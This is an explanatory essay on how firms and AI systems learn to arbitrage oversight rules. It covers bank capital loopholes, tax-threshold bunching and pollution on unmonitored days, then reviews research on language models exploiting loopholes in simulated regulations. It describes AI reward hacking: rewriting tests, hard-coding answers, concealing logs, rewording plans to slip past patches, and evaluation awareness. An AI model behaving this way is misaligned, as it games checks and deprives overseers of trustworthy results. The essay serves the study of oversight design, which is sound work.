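# Designing oversight rules that adaptive learners do not learn to arbitrage

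## What does it mean to learn around an oversight rule?

An oversight rule is a test, threshold, inspection or scoring formula that one party uses to influence behavior it cannot fully observe. A tax authority, for example, sees a business's tax return but not the year of activity it reports. A company that trains an AI system by reward sees a score for each answer, which may not reflect how good the answer is. Whoever sets the rule attaches money, permission or reward to what they can measure, and the people or AI systems subject to it gradually learn what the measurement misses.

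Economists and lawyers have studied how firms, taxpayers and banks learn around oversight rules for half a century, and AI researchers have more recently encountered a version of the problem in training. All of these cases involve an adaptive learner, meaning a person, firm or AI system whose behaviour changes in response to the consequences of its earlier behaviour. An overseer can apply the same known test to such a learner every time, check a random share of its actions, or intervene in ways it cannot observe. A design that works in its first month may be useless by its second year, so designs should be compared by how they perform after the learner has adapted.

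### Arbitrage, violation and concealment

The term "regulatory arbitrage" comes from finance. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) cites two definitions, both about deals. Frank Partnoy's own, from 1997, covers financial transactions designed to cut costs or profit from differences between laws. A later one, by Victor Fleischer, concerns the gap between a deal's economic substance and its regulatory treatment. In the wider sense needed for AI systems as well as banks, regulatory arbitrage means changing conduct so that it meets the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

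In Partnoy's example, a financial institution holds a share worth $100, and capital rules add $1 to the cost of holding it. A derivative contract with the same gains and losses incurs only half that charge, so the same economic position costs $100.50 instead of $101. In ordinary arbitrage, traders buy the cheaper version and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. But this 50-cent saving remains available until somebody changes the rule, however many institutions use it. Such a loophole therefore rewards both slow and quick learners.

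Arbitraging a rule is different from breaking it. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012), Edward Kane distinguishes avoidance, which follows the words of a command but frustrates at least part of its intent, from evasion, which disobeys the command outright. For example, a developer might pay a contractor, or reward an AI model, for making a program pass a set of tests, and forbid any change to the tests. Writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers is arbitrage, because it breaks no instruction but the code is useless for anything else. Rewriting the tests is a violation. Deleting the log that records the rewrite is concealment, which is effort spent making a violation harder to detect.

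Real cases mix arbitrage and concealment. Chile bans catching and selling hake each September, when the fish reproduces. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial in which government agents inspected markets and penalized vendors who sold hake during the ban. Many vendors hid the fish and sold it to customers who asked. Others kept it on ice and said it had been caught in August, before the ban. The August story looks a little like arbitrage because it relies on a date in the rule, but it is concealment because it works only if the vendor lies about when the fish was caught.

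The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More inspections will catch more violations, but concealment makes every inspection less effective, and inspections do nothing about arbitrage if the inspector applies the same test that the conduct was designed to pass. Overseers also differ in what they may punish. Kane observes that parents can treat a child's loophole as disobedience after the fact, while regulators in a democracy mostly cannot. Partnoy thinks scholars concede too much when they describe regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal", and would ask whether the parties reasonably believed they deserved the favourable treatment. A developer training a model is closer to the parent because, if someone notices the stored-answers program, the developer can give it a lower score without having forbidden it.

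### Why measures fail under pressure

Three ideas from economics describe the problem at different depths. The best known is Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart joked at a conference in Sydney that any pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the later version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The entry adds a point that people who quote the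 law often omit, which is that authorities want to show success in meeting their targets, so they may overlook manipulation they can see.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, extend the idea to optimization in general. They write that a metric that helps improve a system can become useless or harmful as a guide under enough optimization pressure.

The Lucas critique explains why the regularities in Goodhart's law break. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the parameters economists estimate from past data summarise decisions people made under the old policy. Forecasters treated these parameters, θ, as constant, but they are a function θ(λ) of the policy rule λ, so a change of policy alters the numbers used to predict its effect. In one of his examples, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether all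 prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more, and the data show output climbing with inflation. If a government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Data on how a learner behaved before a test existed have the same weakness as evidence about the test, because the learner may behave differently once the test is in place.

In what Kane calls the regulatory dialectic, the regulator adapts too. A rule provokes avoidance, avoidance provokes a new rule, and the new rule provokes more avoidance. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, describes the international bank capital standards this way, with avoidance of the first Basel accord leading to the second and third. Avoidance is quick and inventive while re-regulation takes years, and he sees no point at which the process ends. The dialectic is an untested interpretation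 of banking history, and it is pessimistic partly because, in his account, banks lobby and help to write the loopholes. But the difference in speed does not depend on lobbying, and can arise wherever learners adjust more often than regulators revise the rule.

### How firms learn and how models learn

Some firms get around rules deliberately, by hiring lawyers to look for gaps in the text. But firms also copy whatever seems to work for their competitors, and those that lose money go out of business, so an industry can adapt without much thought from anyone in it.

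Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, describes the extreme case, in which selection changes a population even if none of its members adapts. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations, an observer can predict with confidence which road will still have traffic later. In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm changes even if no individual firm does. By the same reasoning, an industry can come to exploit a loophole that no manager looked for.

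Alchian argues that trial and error leads towards the best action only if the learner can tell success from failure and each small step is an improvement. He compares the learner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which climbs to the top of one rock and cannot tell that the mound goes higher. Comparisons with earlier results also become unreliable when conditions keep changing. An overseer therefore has some influence over how fast firms learn, through what it lets them observe and how long it keeps a rule unchanged.

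An AI model in training is more like the Chicago travellers than the lawyers. Researchers call the trained model a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's internal numbers, called parameters. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the most common algorithms at this stage are policy-gradient methods. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains their key idea as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher return and lowering the probability of those that lead to lower return. *Uncalibrated Reasoning*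 (2025) adds that actions with above-average expected reward become more likely and the rest become less likely.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to the programming task. Suppose a passing program earns 1 and a failing one earns nothing. Honest work passes six times in ten, so it earns 0.6 on average, while rewriting the tests always earns 1. Let the model take this shortcut with probability s. In the simplest possible policy, where a single adjustable number sets s, the average training step moves that number in proportion to

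s(1 − s)(R_S − R_H),

where R_S and R_H are the average rewards for the shortcut and for honest work. If the model tries the shortcut once in a hundred attempts, its average reward is 0.604. The shortcut stands 0.396 above that and honest work 0.004 below, so training favours the shortcut, weakly at first. By the time s reaches one half, the push is about 25 times as strong. And if s is exactly zero nothing happens at all, because training cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes. A real language model has billions of parameters shared across all its tasks, so the formula is a guide to the direction of learning and a poor guide to its speed.

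None of this requires the model to want anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to AI training. In its account, a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward, and a better but costlier measure of true quality the gold reward. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by means that do not serve the intended goal. The term is wider than arbitrage because it covers the stored answers as well as the rewritten tests.

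Even if its parameters no longer change, a deployed model can also adapt within a single task by reasoning about who will check the work, how, and whether the whole situation is a test. The ability to tell that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The comparison with the lawyers is fairer here, since this adaptation happens through reasoning and can take only minutes. The same model may also carry habits from training, so an oversight design has to handle both.

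### What each design needs in order to last

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak give a practical reason not to judge a rule too early. Its short-run effects come from a period before the regulated parties have had a chance to adjust. An oversight design is stable under learning if its effect on the outcome that matters persists after the learner has adapted to it. For the hake ban, that outcome is how much illegal fish a customer can buy in September, and counting only the fish on open display would have made enforcement look more effective than it was.

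A fixed rule is a test, threshold or scoring formula that is known or learnable and works the same way every time. For the rule to be stable, its designer has to assume that the learner knows it completely. Either the actions that score best must also serve the rule's purpose, across everything the learner could do and not only what it used to do, or gaming the rule must leave the learner worse off. When a threshold fails this condition, the failure often shows up as bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the line.

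In a randomized audit, the overseer checks a randomly chosen share of actions. The learner may know the size of that share, what the auditor looks for and the sanction, which is the penalty for a detected violation. It must not know the audit draw, which decides whether a particular action is checked. Stability then depends on the sanction being large enough and on the audit finding violations in the actions it checks. An agent that hides evidence or learns the draw in advance undermines both conditions.

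A hidden intervention is a check or correction that the learner cannot observe, either when it acts or through its later rewards. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a developer secretly lowers the reward for some bad answers. Even if the model never notices the check, training makes those answers less likely, as intended, but also favours any bad answers the check misses. The check is therefore not hidden, because it affects the rewards the model learns from.

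As another hidden check, the researchers in the Chilean trial sent mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers and tried to buy hake. The shoppers only gathered data, while inspectors imposed the penalties, so vendors learned nothing from selling to a shopper. This kept the data reliable, but a check without consequences also does not deter anyone. The nearest equivalent in AI work is a held-out measure, which developers use neither to train a model nor to choose between models.

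Secrecy also makes people's responses harder to predict, as Lucas argued about economic policy. People respond predictably when they understand the rule they face. When a government changes course without any announced pattern, they work out the change only gradually, and an outsider has little basis for forecasting their behaviour. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them into their confidence. An overseer who relies on hidden interventions gives up that predictability in the hope that learners will adapt more slowly.

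### When an audit deters

Gary Becker's economic theory of crime supplies the standard condition for deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. With income Y from the offence, a probability p of conviction and a punishment worth f, the expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

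where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f lowers the total.

The programming task turns this into numbers. Honest work still earns 0.6 on average and the shortcut 1. An audit now takes place with probability p and always detects the shortcut, which then loses its reward and costs a fine F besides. For a firm the fine is money; for a model in training it is a negative reward. The shortcut earns 1 with probability 1 − p and −F with probability p, an average of 1 − p(1 + F). Audits deter it when that is no more than 0.6, which gives

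p(1 + F) ≥ 0.4.

| Audit probability p | Smallest fine F that deters |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 39 |

The top row shows forfeiture, where a learner caught taking a shortcut loses the reward for the task and nothing more. An overseer with no other sanction has to audit 40% of the work. An overseer that can audit only 5% needs a fine of at least seven times the full reward.

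Agarwal and colleagues derive a deterrence margin of the same form for AI training. It is the audit probability times what a caught model loses, minus the extra gain from misbehaving. Here it equals p(1 + F) − 0.4. The gap between the two rewards in the training formula, R_S − R_H, is this margin with its sign reversed. So a model that calculates nothing turns away from misbehavior at the same point as a calculating offender who cares only about average payoffs.

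Becker concluded from his version that, if offenders care only about the average punishment, a low chance of conviction (p) with a severe punishment (f) deters as well as a high p with a low f, and is cheaper because catching people costs money. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk. He also noted that experienced judges tend to believe the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. In his framework, that belief implies that offenders like risk.

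Policy-gradient training maximizes average reward, so in theory a model falls under the neutral case. In practice, it learns from a finite sample. If the model takes the shortcut once in a hundred attempts and audits cover 5% of the work, an audit catches a shortcut about once in 2,000 attempts. Until that first happens, every shortcut in the training record has earned the full reward, however large the fine is.

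## How do firms get around fixed, published rules?

A firm can read a published rule and work out in advance what any change in its conduct would cost or save, whereas it learns about random audits slowly, one inspection at a time. Economists have caught firms using their knowledge of a rule by comparing what the rule measures with something it leaves out, such as the losses on a bank's loans or the air pollution visible from a satellite.

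### Bank capital: the charge falls and the risk stays

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the international Basel standards, regulators multiply each asset by a risk weight and require capital of roughly 8% of the total. A $100 loan with a weight of 100% needs $8 of capital, and the same loan with a weight of 10% needs 80 cents. Shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do, so banks have a reason to look for low weights.

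Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, large banks got around fixed, published rules by using conduits, companies set up only to hold financial assets. A conduit bought mortgages and other loans that lasted three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that usually lasts 30 days or less, and sold new paper whenever the old paper fell due. Investors regarded the paper as safe because the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit could not. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, examined how these promises affected the banks' capital and who bore the losses.

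Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the assets, so US rules required it to hold as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity guarantee applied only while the assets were not in default, and regulators regarded it as cover for a temporary shortage of cash. They required no capital for it at first, and a tenth of the normal amount from 2004.

The gap lay in the definition of default, which banks tied to slow-moving measures such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so if the assets went bad, investors could stop buying new paper and collect their money before the assets officially defaulted. The bank then had to take the assets back at full price. It therefore still carried almost all of the risk, even though its capital charge on $100 of loans had fallen from $8 to 80 cents.

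In a rough calculation by Acharya and colleagues, a conduit earned its bank about 10 cents a year on each $100 of assets. Holding full capital against those assets would have added about 40 cents to the cost of financing them, turning the profit into a loss of 30 cents. Conduits were therefore profitable only because the rule let banks hold less than full capital against them.

Banks' use of liquidity guarantees fits that explanation. Among 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets, those with less equity per dollar of assets had more paper under these guarantees in 2000–2006. An equity ratio one standard deviation lower went with extra exposure equal to about 40% of the average. Banks' use of credit guarantees, which carried nearly the same risk but saved no capital, was unrelated to their equity ratios. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators demanded full capital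 for conduit assets, banks did not sponsor conduits. These are correlations, but it is hard to think of another motive that would produce all of them.

The official capital ratio, by contrast, was a poor predictor of which banks were using conduits. Acharya and colleagues expected this, since a bank that uses a loophole to keep its ratio up will not look short of capital on that ratio. A supervisor relying on the ratio would have had trouble seeing the problem.

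In August 2007 investors began refusing to renew the paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. No paper under a liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. The actual losses on the conduits' assets are not public, but assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank would have needed 80% more capital to cover its conduits at the normal rate. It was the first bank to need a bailout, on 17 August.

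### When the bank supplies the measurement

Like the conduit rule, the weights on ordinary lending were crude. A loan to a solid company usually needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. The second Basel accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks replace the flat weight with one based on their own statistical models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The main input was the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to meet its debts within the next year.

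Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates with the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The reform's gradual rollout gave them an unusually good comparison. Each bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, and this could take five years. Meanwhile, it also reported default estimates for the loans it had not yet moved, although those estimates had no effect on its capital. A company that borrowed from two banks could therefore have two estimates of its default risk, only one of which was used to set a capital charge.

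Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital required for all loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The models underestimated defaults in every year up to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck in one recession does not explain the underestimates.

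The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with lower risk estimates. This suggests that the people setting interest rates knew about risk that the models left out. Underestimation was worst at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the system that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Still, managers do not seem to have simply lowered the numbers, since the estimates for existing loans did not change noticeably when those loans moved to the new system. The problem was mostly in new lending. The models underestimated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. These differences are large compared with the median estimate of 0.38%. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about outright fraud, and they think the reform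 changed the banks' incentives in a way that made the models less accurate.

This could happen without a plan. A large bank may have more than a hundred risk models with thousands of parameters, and each involves choices that a reasonable analyst could make either way. If choices that reduce the capital charge are slightly more likely to survive internal review, the estimates drift down. This would resemble Alchian's account of firms that adapt through selection. Most of this drift would also count as arbitrage because supervisors had approved the models, although a bank that knowingly reports too low an estimate is breaking the rule.

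### A revenue threshold: how to measure bunching

A special unit of Spain's tax authority oversees firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, but tax rates and filing requirements are the same above and below the threshold. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) used company accounts from 1995 to 2007, when the threshold stayed fixed, to see whether firms avoided crossing it. The data cover more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

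Economists looked for firms bunching just below the threshold. Nobody can observe how many firms would have been there without the threshold, so economists have to estimate that number.

1. Sort the firms by reported revenue into bins €100,000 wide, and count the firms in each. Large firms are rarer than small ones, so the counts should decline smoothly. Near €6 million they do not: the bins just below are too full and those just above too empty.
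2. Set aside a window around the threshold that contains the whole disturbance.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window, and extend it across the gap. The curve stands in for the world without the threshold.
4. Subtract the curve from the actual counts below the line. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms per bin and the bins below the threshold hold 500 firms too many. About 500 firms should also be missing above it.
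5. Turn the excess into money. A thousand firms per €100,000 is 10 firms per €1,000, so 500 firms would fill a stretch €50,000 wide. The threshold has in effect emptied that much of the range above it.

The last step assumes that every firm within reach moves. If half of them don't move, the 500 that did must have come from a range €100,000 wide, so they responded twice as strongly as the simple estimate implies.

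Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate by the simple method that Spanish firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. This average understates the reduction among firms that did bunch. After allowing for the costs that keep some firms from adjusting their revenue, they put the average reduction among those that bunched between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7% of revenue.

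The World Bank's Development Impact blog calls the assumption of a smooth underlying distribution crucial to these estimates, because without it researchers need other evidence to work out how many people manipulated their numbers. Another policy with the same threshold could also cause a pile-up. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez checked other rules that depend on firm size and found that these did not explain the pile-up in their data. They also got similar answers when they drew the smooth curve in different ways.

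A pile-up of firms just below the threshold could mean that they sold less or only that they reported less. Comparing costs on the two sides of the threshold helps distinguish these explanations. If productive firms had held back their sales to stay small, they would have needed less material and labour for each euro of revenue than other firms, so both cost shares would jump up above the threshold. In the data, the wage share did jump up, but the materials share dropped sharply. That fits firms below the threshold hiding some sales, exaggerating their purchases and paying some wages off the books.

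The bunching of Spanish firms below the €6 million threshold is only partly arbitrage. A firm that turns down an order to stay below the threshold complies with the rule, but one that hides the sale breaks tax law and uses the threshold to make detection less likely. A bunching estimate includes both responses, so an overseer needs further evidence to tell them apart.

### Pollution on the days without monitoring

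A rule can also leave some periods unmonitored. Under the US Clean Air Act, an area that fails the national air quality standards may have to impose costly controls on local industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had some of the monitors used to check these standards run only once every three, six or twelve days, because a technician has to visit them to collect a filter. It published the schedule on its website.

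Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that ran every sixth day. Over time, a six-day cycle falls equally often on each day of the week, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends cannot produce a gap. Zou found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days because pollution fell briefly when the monitors were running. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that some local governments helped to coordinate the reduction.

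The average gap was small, at 1.6% for 2001–2013, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). But it rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good. The gap also vanished at sites where the monitor had permanently shut down, though it should have continued there if a natural six-day cycle were the cause.

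The agency's internal inspectors repeated the analysis with data for 2014–2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on off days near monitors that ran every third day, while the result for six-day monitors was inconclusive. When the inspectors tested each site separately, 151 of the 423 sites with intermittent monitoring had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, compared with 22 of the 609 daily sites. Their pollution estimates combine satellite data with readings from the monitors themselves, which makes the estimates a less independent check than satellite data alone. The EPA's air office said that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses. It had already agreed to stop publishing the monitoring calendar, and stopped in December 2024.

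The state and local agencies that run the monitors may be responding too. The inspectors found that pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, which factories can't predict from a calendar. The agencies, however, could schedule maintenance for a day when they expect dirty air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a way to detect such scheduling, using pollution alerts to identify the days when a local government expected bad air. An earlier EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors had more missing data on highly polluted days, but found no such tendency in the network as a whole. The inspectors did not identify deliberate misconduct at any of the sites they screened.

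Banks can do something similar when a rule is based only on their accounts from the last day of each quarter, about one day in ninety. Suppose a bank has $4 of capital for every $100 of assets and wants to report a ratio of 5%. On the last day of the quarter, it can let $20 of overnight loans expire and use the cash to repay its own overnight borrowing. It then reports $4 of capital against $80 of assets, and lends the money out again the next morning. Regulators call this window dressing. It is easy with overnight loans, which end by themselves, and much harder with mortgages.

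### Why many firms leave the gaps alone

Many firms do not exploit these gaps. The median bank in the conduit study had no conduit exposure, although every bank in the sample was large. Only 45 of 1,603 German banks applied to use their own risk models. Nearly two thirds of the intermittently monitored sites showed no sign of dirtier air on days without monitoring.

Cost partly limits how much firms use loopholes. A German bank that wanted to use its own models needed an expensive risk management system and had to show that it had already relied on the models for at least three years. Conduits had to keep paying more interest on their paper than financial companies paid on ordinary commercial paper. Manela's *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (2016) uses this expense to measure how much the capital rule cost banks. A profit-maximizing bank will keep using a loophole until the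 last dollar of capital relief costs as much as it is worth, so the price of using the loophole shows what the bank would pay to escape the rule.

That price was low. Manela and Roni Kisin estimate that raising the main capital requirement by one percentage point would have cost the average bank using conduits about $14 million a year, or 0.4% of its profits. Their upper bound, which deliberately overstates the cost of the loophole, is about $140 million. Banks fought higher requirements much harder than the $14 million estimate would suggest. One explanation Manela offers is that they could meet a higher official ratio without becoming much safer.

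Only 18 US banking groups used the loophole, but they held about half of all US bank assets. The 45 German banks accounted for about half of the lending in their sample. A high cost of entry deters small firms more than large ones, so counting the firms that stay out can make a rule look much safer than it is. In Germany, the banks that adopted the models also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others, so the rule gave an advantage to the firms best able to work around it.

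Investors can impose some discipline where regulators do not. Chen (2022) found that US stock investors valued banks less when the short maturity of their conduits' paper meant that the banks would bear the losses. Banks whose market value was more sensitive to this cost held larger capital buffers. But conduit paper in the US market doubled between January 2004 and July 2007, so investor discipline did not stop its growth.

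Firms also differ in how easily they can change what they do. A wood products factory can move some production to another day, while an electricity company has to meet demand as it comes. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Zou's work, the counties with the largest pollution gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining. Industry representatives told the EPA that tracking the monitors was not worth the expense, which may well be true for many plants. In Spain, manufacturers and wholesalers bunched more than shops and restaurants. Their sales to other businesses leave records that auditors can match, so they had more to fear from closer monitoring.

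Much of firms' restraint seems to come from having little need to game the rule. Counties with clean air had almost no pollution gap, and banks with plenty of equity made less use of conduits. There is little reason to expect the same restraint once the rule binds. An overseer who tests a rule while most firms can easily meet it will probably underestimate how much they will game it after the standard tightens.

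Finding the gap took little effort in any of these cases. The EPA posted its calendar online, and the Spanish threshold was a single round number. The rating agency Moody's explained in a 2003 guide that conduits let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital. The German banks had built the models themselves. Firms that used the gap also gave up little of what the rule was supposed to limit. Banks kept the risky loans, and factories could make up the next day for what they had held back.

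## Do AI systems get around fixed rules too?

AI models can get around fixed rules even when nobody asks them to look for gaps. The clearest evidence comes from simulated versions of real regulations, where a small language model trained only to score well found most of the loopholes people had once used. It is hard to tell how much of this the model learned from reward and how much it already knew from text it was trained on earlier.

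### Old loopholes in simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments to study "societal hacking", their term for regulatory arbitrage by a model trained on reward. Thirty-two environments reconstruct real rules, on matters such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, whose loopholes regulators later closed. The researchers removed the later amendments from the text and kept them as an answer key. For another 20, a language model wrote realistic new rules with a planted loophole, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 have the same structure but are set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model cannot rely on familiar names.

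In each environment, the model reads the rules, its role and a table of points, then writes a plan in ordinary language. The social media environment, for example, awards a point for every 1,000 views and deducts 100 if the platform suspends the account. The model is told to score as highly as possible, with no mention of loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator. It matches the plan to actions on a list that the first model cannot see, works out their consequences from a fixed description, and adds up the points.

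The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for ten rounds of six plans in each environment. A plan earned nothing if it broke a ban added in an earlier round. Otherwise it earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the six. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini wrote a patch, a new clause meant to close it, which was added to the rules for the next round.

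The trained model found the loopholes behind 61.25% of the historical amendments, averaged over the 32 environments. Simanaitis (2026), in *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AND LOOPHOLES*, quotes a news report in *Science* that gives the figure as more than 60%, which is correct only for the historical environments. In the other two groups, the model found about 52%. Four other open models trained the same way found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes.

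Gemini also labelled whether a plan exploited the weakness that an amendment had closed. People labelled 100 of these cases themselves and agreed with Gemini's labels on 93. But the measure counts broad plans as matches too easily. One plan about airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment.

Another worry is that the model learned to please the simulator instead of exploiting the rules. Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, and it chose correctly 53.7% of the time, little better than chance. This is only partly reassuring, because training can build habits a model cannot put into words. The researchers treat their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real-world damage.

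### What the model already knew

The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so finding them does not prove that training taught the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore compared training with three ways of producing the same number of plans without changing the model's parameters. In the simplest, the model wrote 60 plans all at once. In the second, it wrote them in rounds and saw the new patches each time. The third was an evolutionary search, which kept the best plans and had the model combine and alter them.

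| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes, realistic setting | Planted loopholes, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Rounds with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training by reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Most of the headline figure reflects what the model could do before any training on these environments. It could find 53.75% of the historical loopholes at that point, and training added 7.5 percentage points. In the invented worlds, the trained model found 8.5 percentage points fewer loopholes than the untrained model did by writing 60 plans at once.

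Some of that is probably memory, since amendments, court rulings and news reports about the real loopholes may well have been in the model's training text. Nobody had written about the loopholes in the invented worlds, so the model could not have remembered them and seems to have drawn on a general familiarity with how people game rules.

Models can also find gaps in real law. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find many weaknesses in German law that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had recorded before. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found that a prompt containing a goal and an ambiguous instruction can be enough for a model to spot and exploit the ambiguity.

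Other results do point to learning from reward. In the social media environment, a model's best score with training was about 25 times as high as it reached when it only saw the patches. A model trained on the historical rules also found more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on those environments. The gap was more than 15 points at its widest, although picking the best moment in training makes it look larger. Outside simulated regulation, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test of tool-using models in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a sibling model trained by reward. The difference is large, but it comes from one family of models.

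The results from the drug patent environment are hard to interpret. The patches followed the order of real reforms, from a 2003 law to a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and then moved on to proposals that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of training finding something new. But Gemini wrote the patches, and the reforms and the debate about them were public, so the sequence may come largely from the training data of one or both models.

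Knowledge from text can also help a model learn from reward. Training cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes, but the model can try something it has read about, and reward can then make that action common. In the historical environments, the first successful strategy alone matched 44% of the amendments on average. A firm gets a similar head start when it hires a lawyer who has seen the loophole before. A learner may therefore exploit gaps in the first round, even if the overseer expects it to need time to find them.

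### Patches, penalties and refusals

In Kane's account of banking, avoidance persists partly because regulators take years to respond. In the simulation, the model kept finding loopholes even though regulators responded after every round.

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five historical environments. The model found 219 distinct loopholes, from 12 under the salary cap rules of US professional basketball to 65 in airline tickets, and the rules gained 198 patches. Many patches banned a plan's wording but not its mechanism, so the model could produce much the same scheme in more compliant language. In an interview quoted by Simanaitis, Liu doubts that anyone could patch society's rules completely.

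The patches did help, however. Scores in four of the five environments peaked early and then declined. In the last round, one of the six airline plans passed, and no plans passed in the other four environments. The rules never ran out of loopholes, but later loopholes generally earned less. Patching therefore looks less effective when judged by the number of loopholes than by the scores.

Penalties seemed to have even less effect. Raising them to 20 times their normal size delayed the first successful plan but barely changed the share of loopholes the model found. This is only weak evidence against the large fines in Becker's theory, because the experiment limited how much a plan could lose. A plan that respected the patches always earned between 0.5 and 2, so no penalty could reduce its reward by more than 1.5, and a plan that never triggered a penalty lost nothing.

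The researchers also tried several changes to the training in three of the environments, where the model normally found 70% of the loopholes. The most effective change, making the model's plans less varied, cut that to 57%. It probably worked by limiting the exploration that training depends on, so it may also hinder useful learning.

Safeguards based on the model's own judgement caught little. When the prompt told it to hack the system and find a loophole, the model often refused. When the prompt asked for the highest score, it almost never refused, although its plans exploited the same kinds of gaps. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was better at recognising plans that explicitly mentioned law or ethics than those that relied on an ambiguous procedure. In such cases the harm comes from the plan's outcome, so a filter that looks for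 harmful requests misses it.

### Why a partial measure draws effort away

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens. It adapts a 1991 result by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. In the paper, the worker is an AI model with a fixed amount of effort, and the evaluator measures only some of the qualities that matter. The equilibrium is the division of effort that the model cannot improve on, given how its work is scored.

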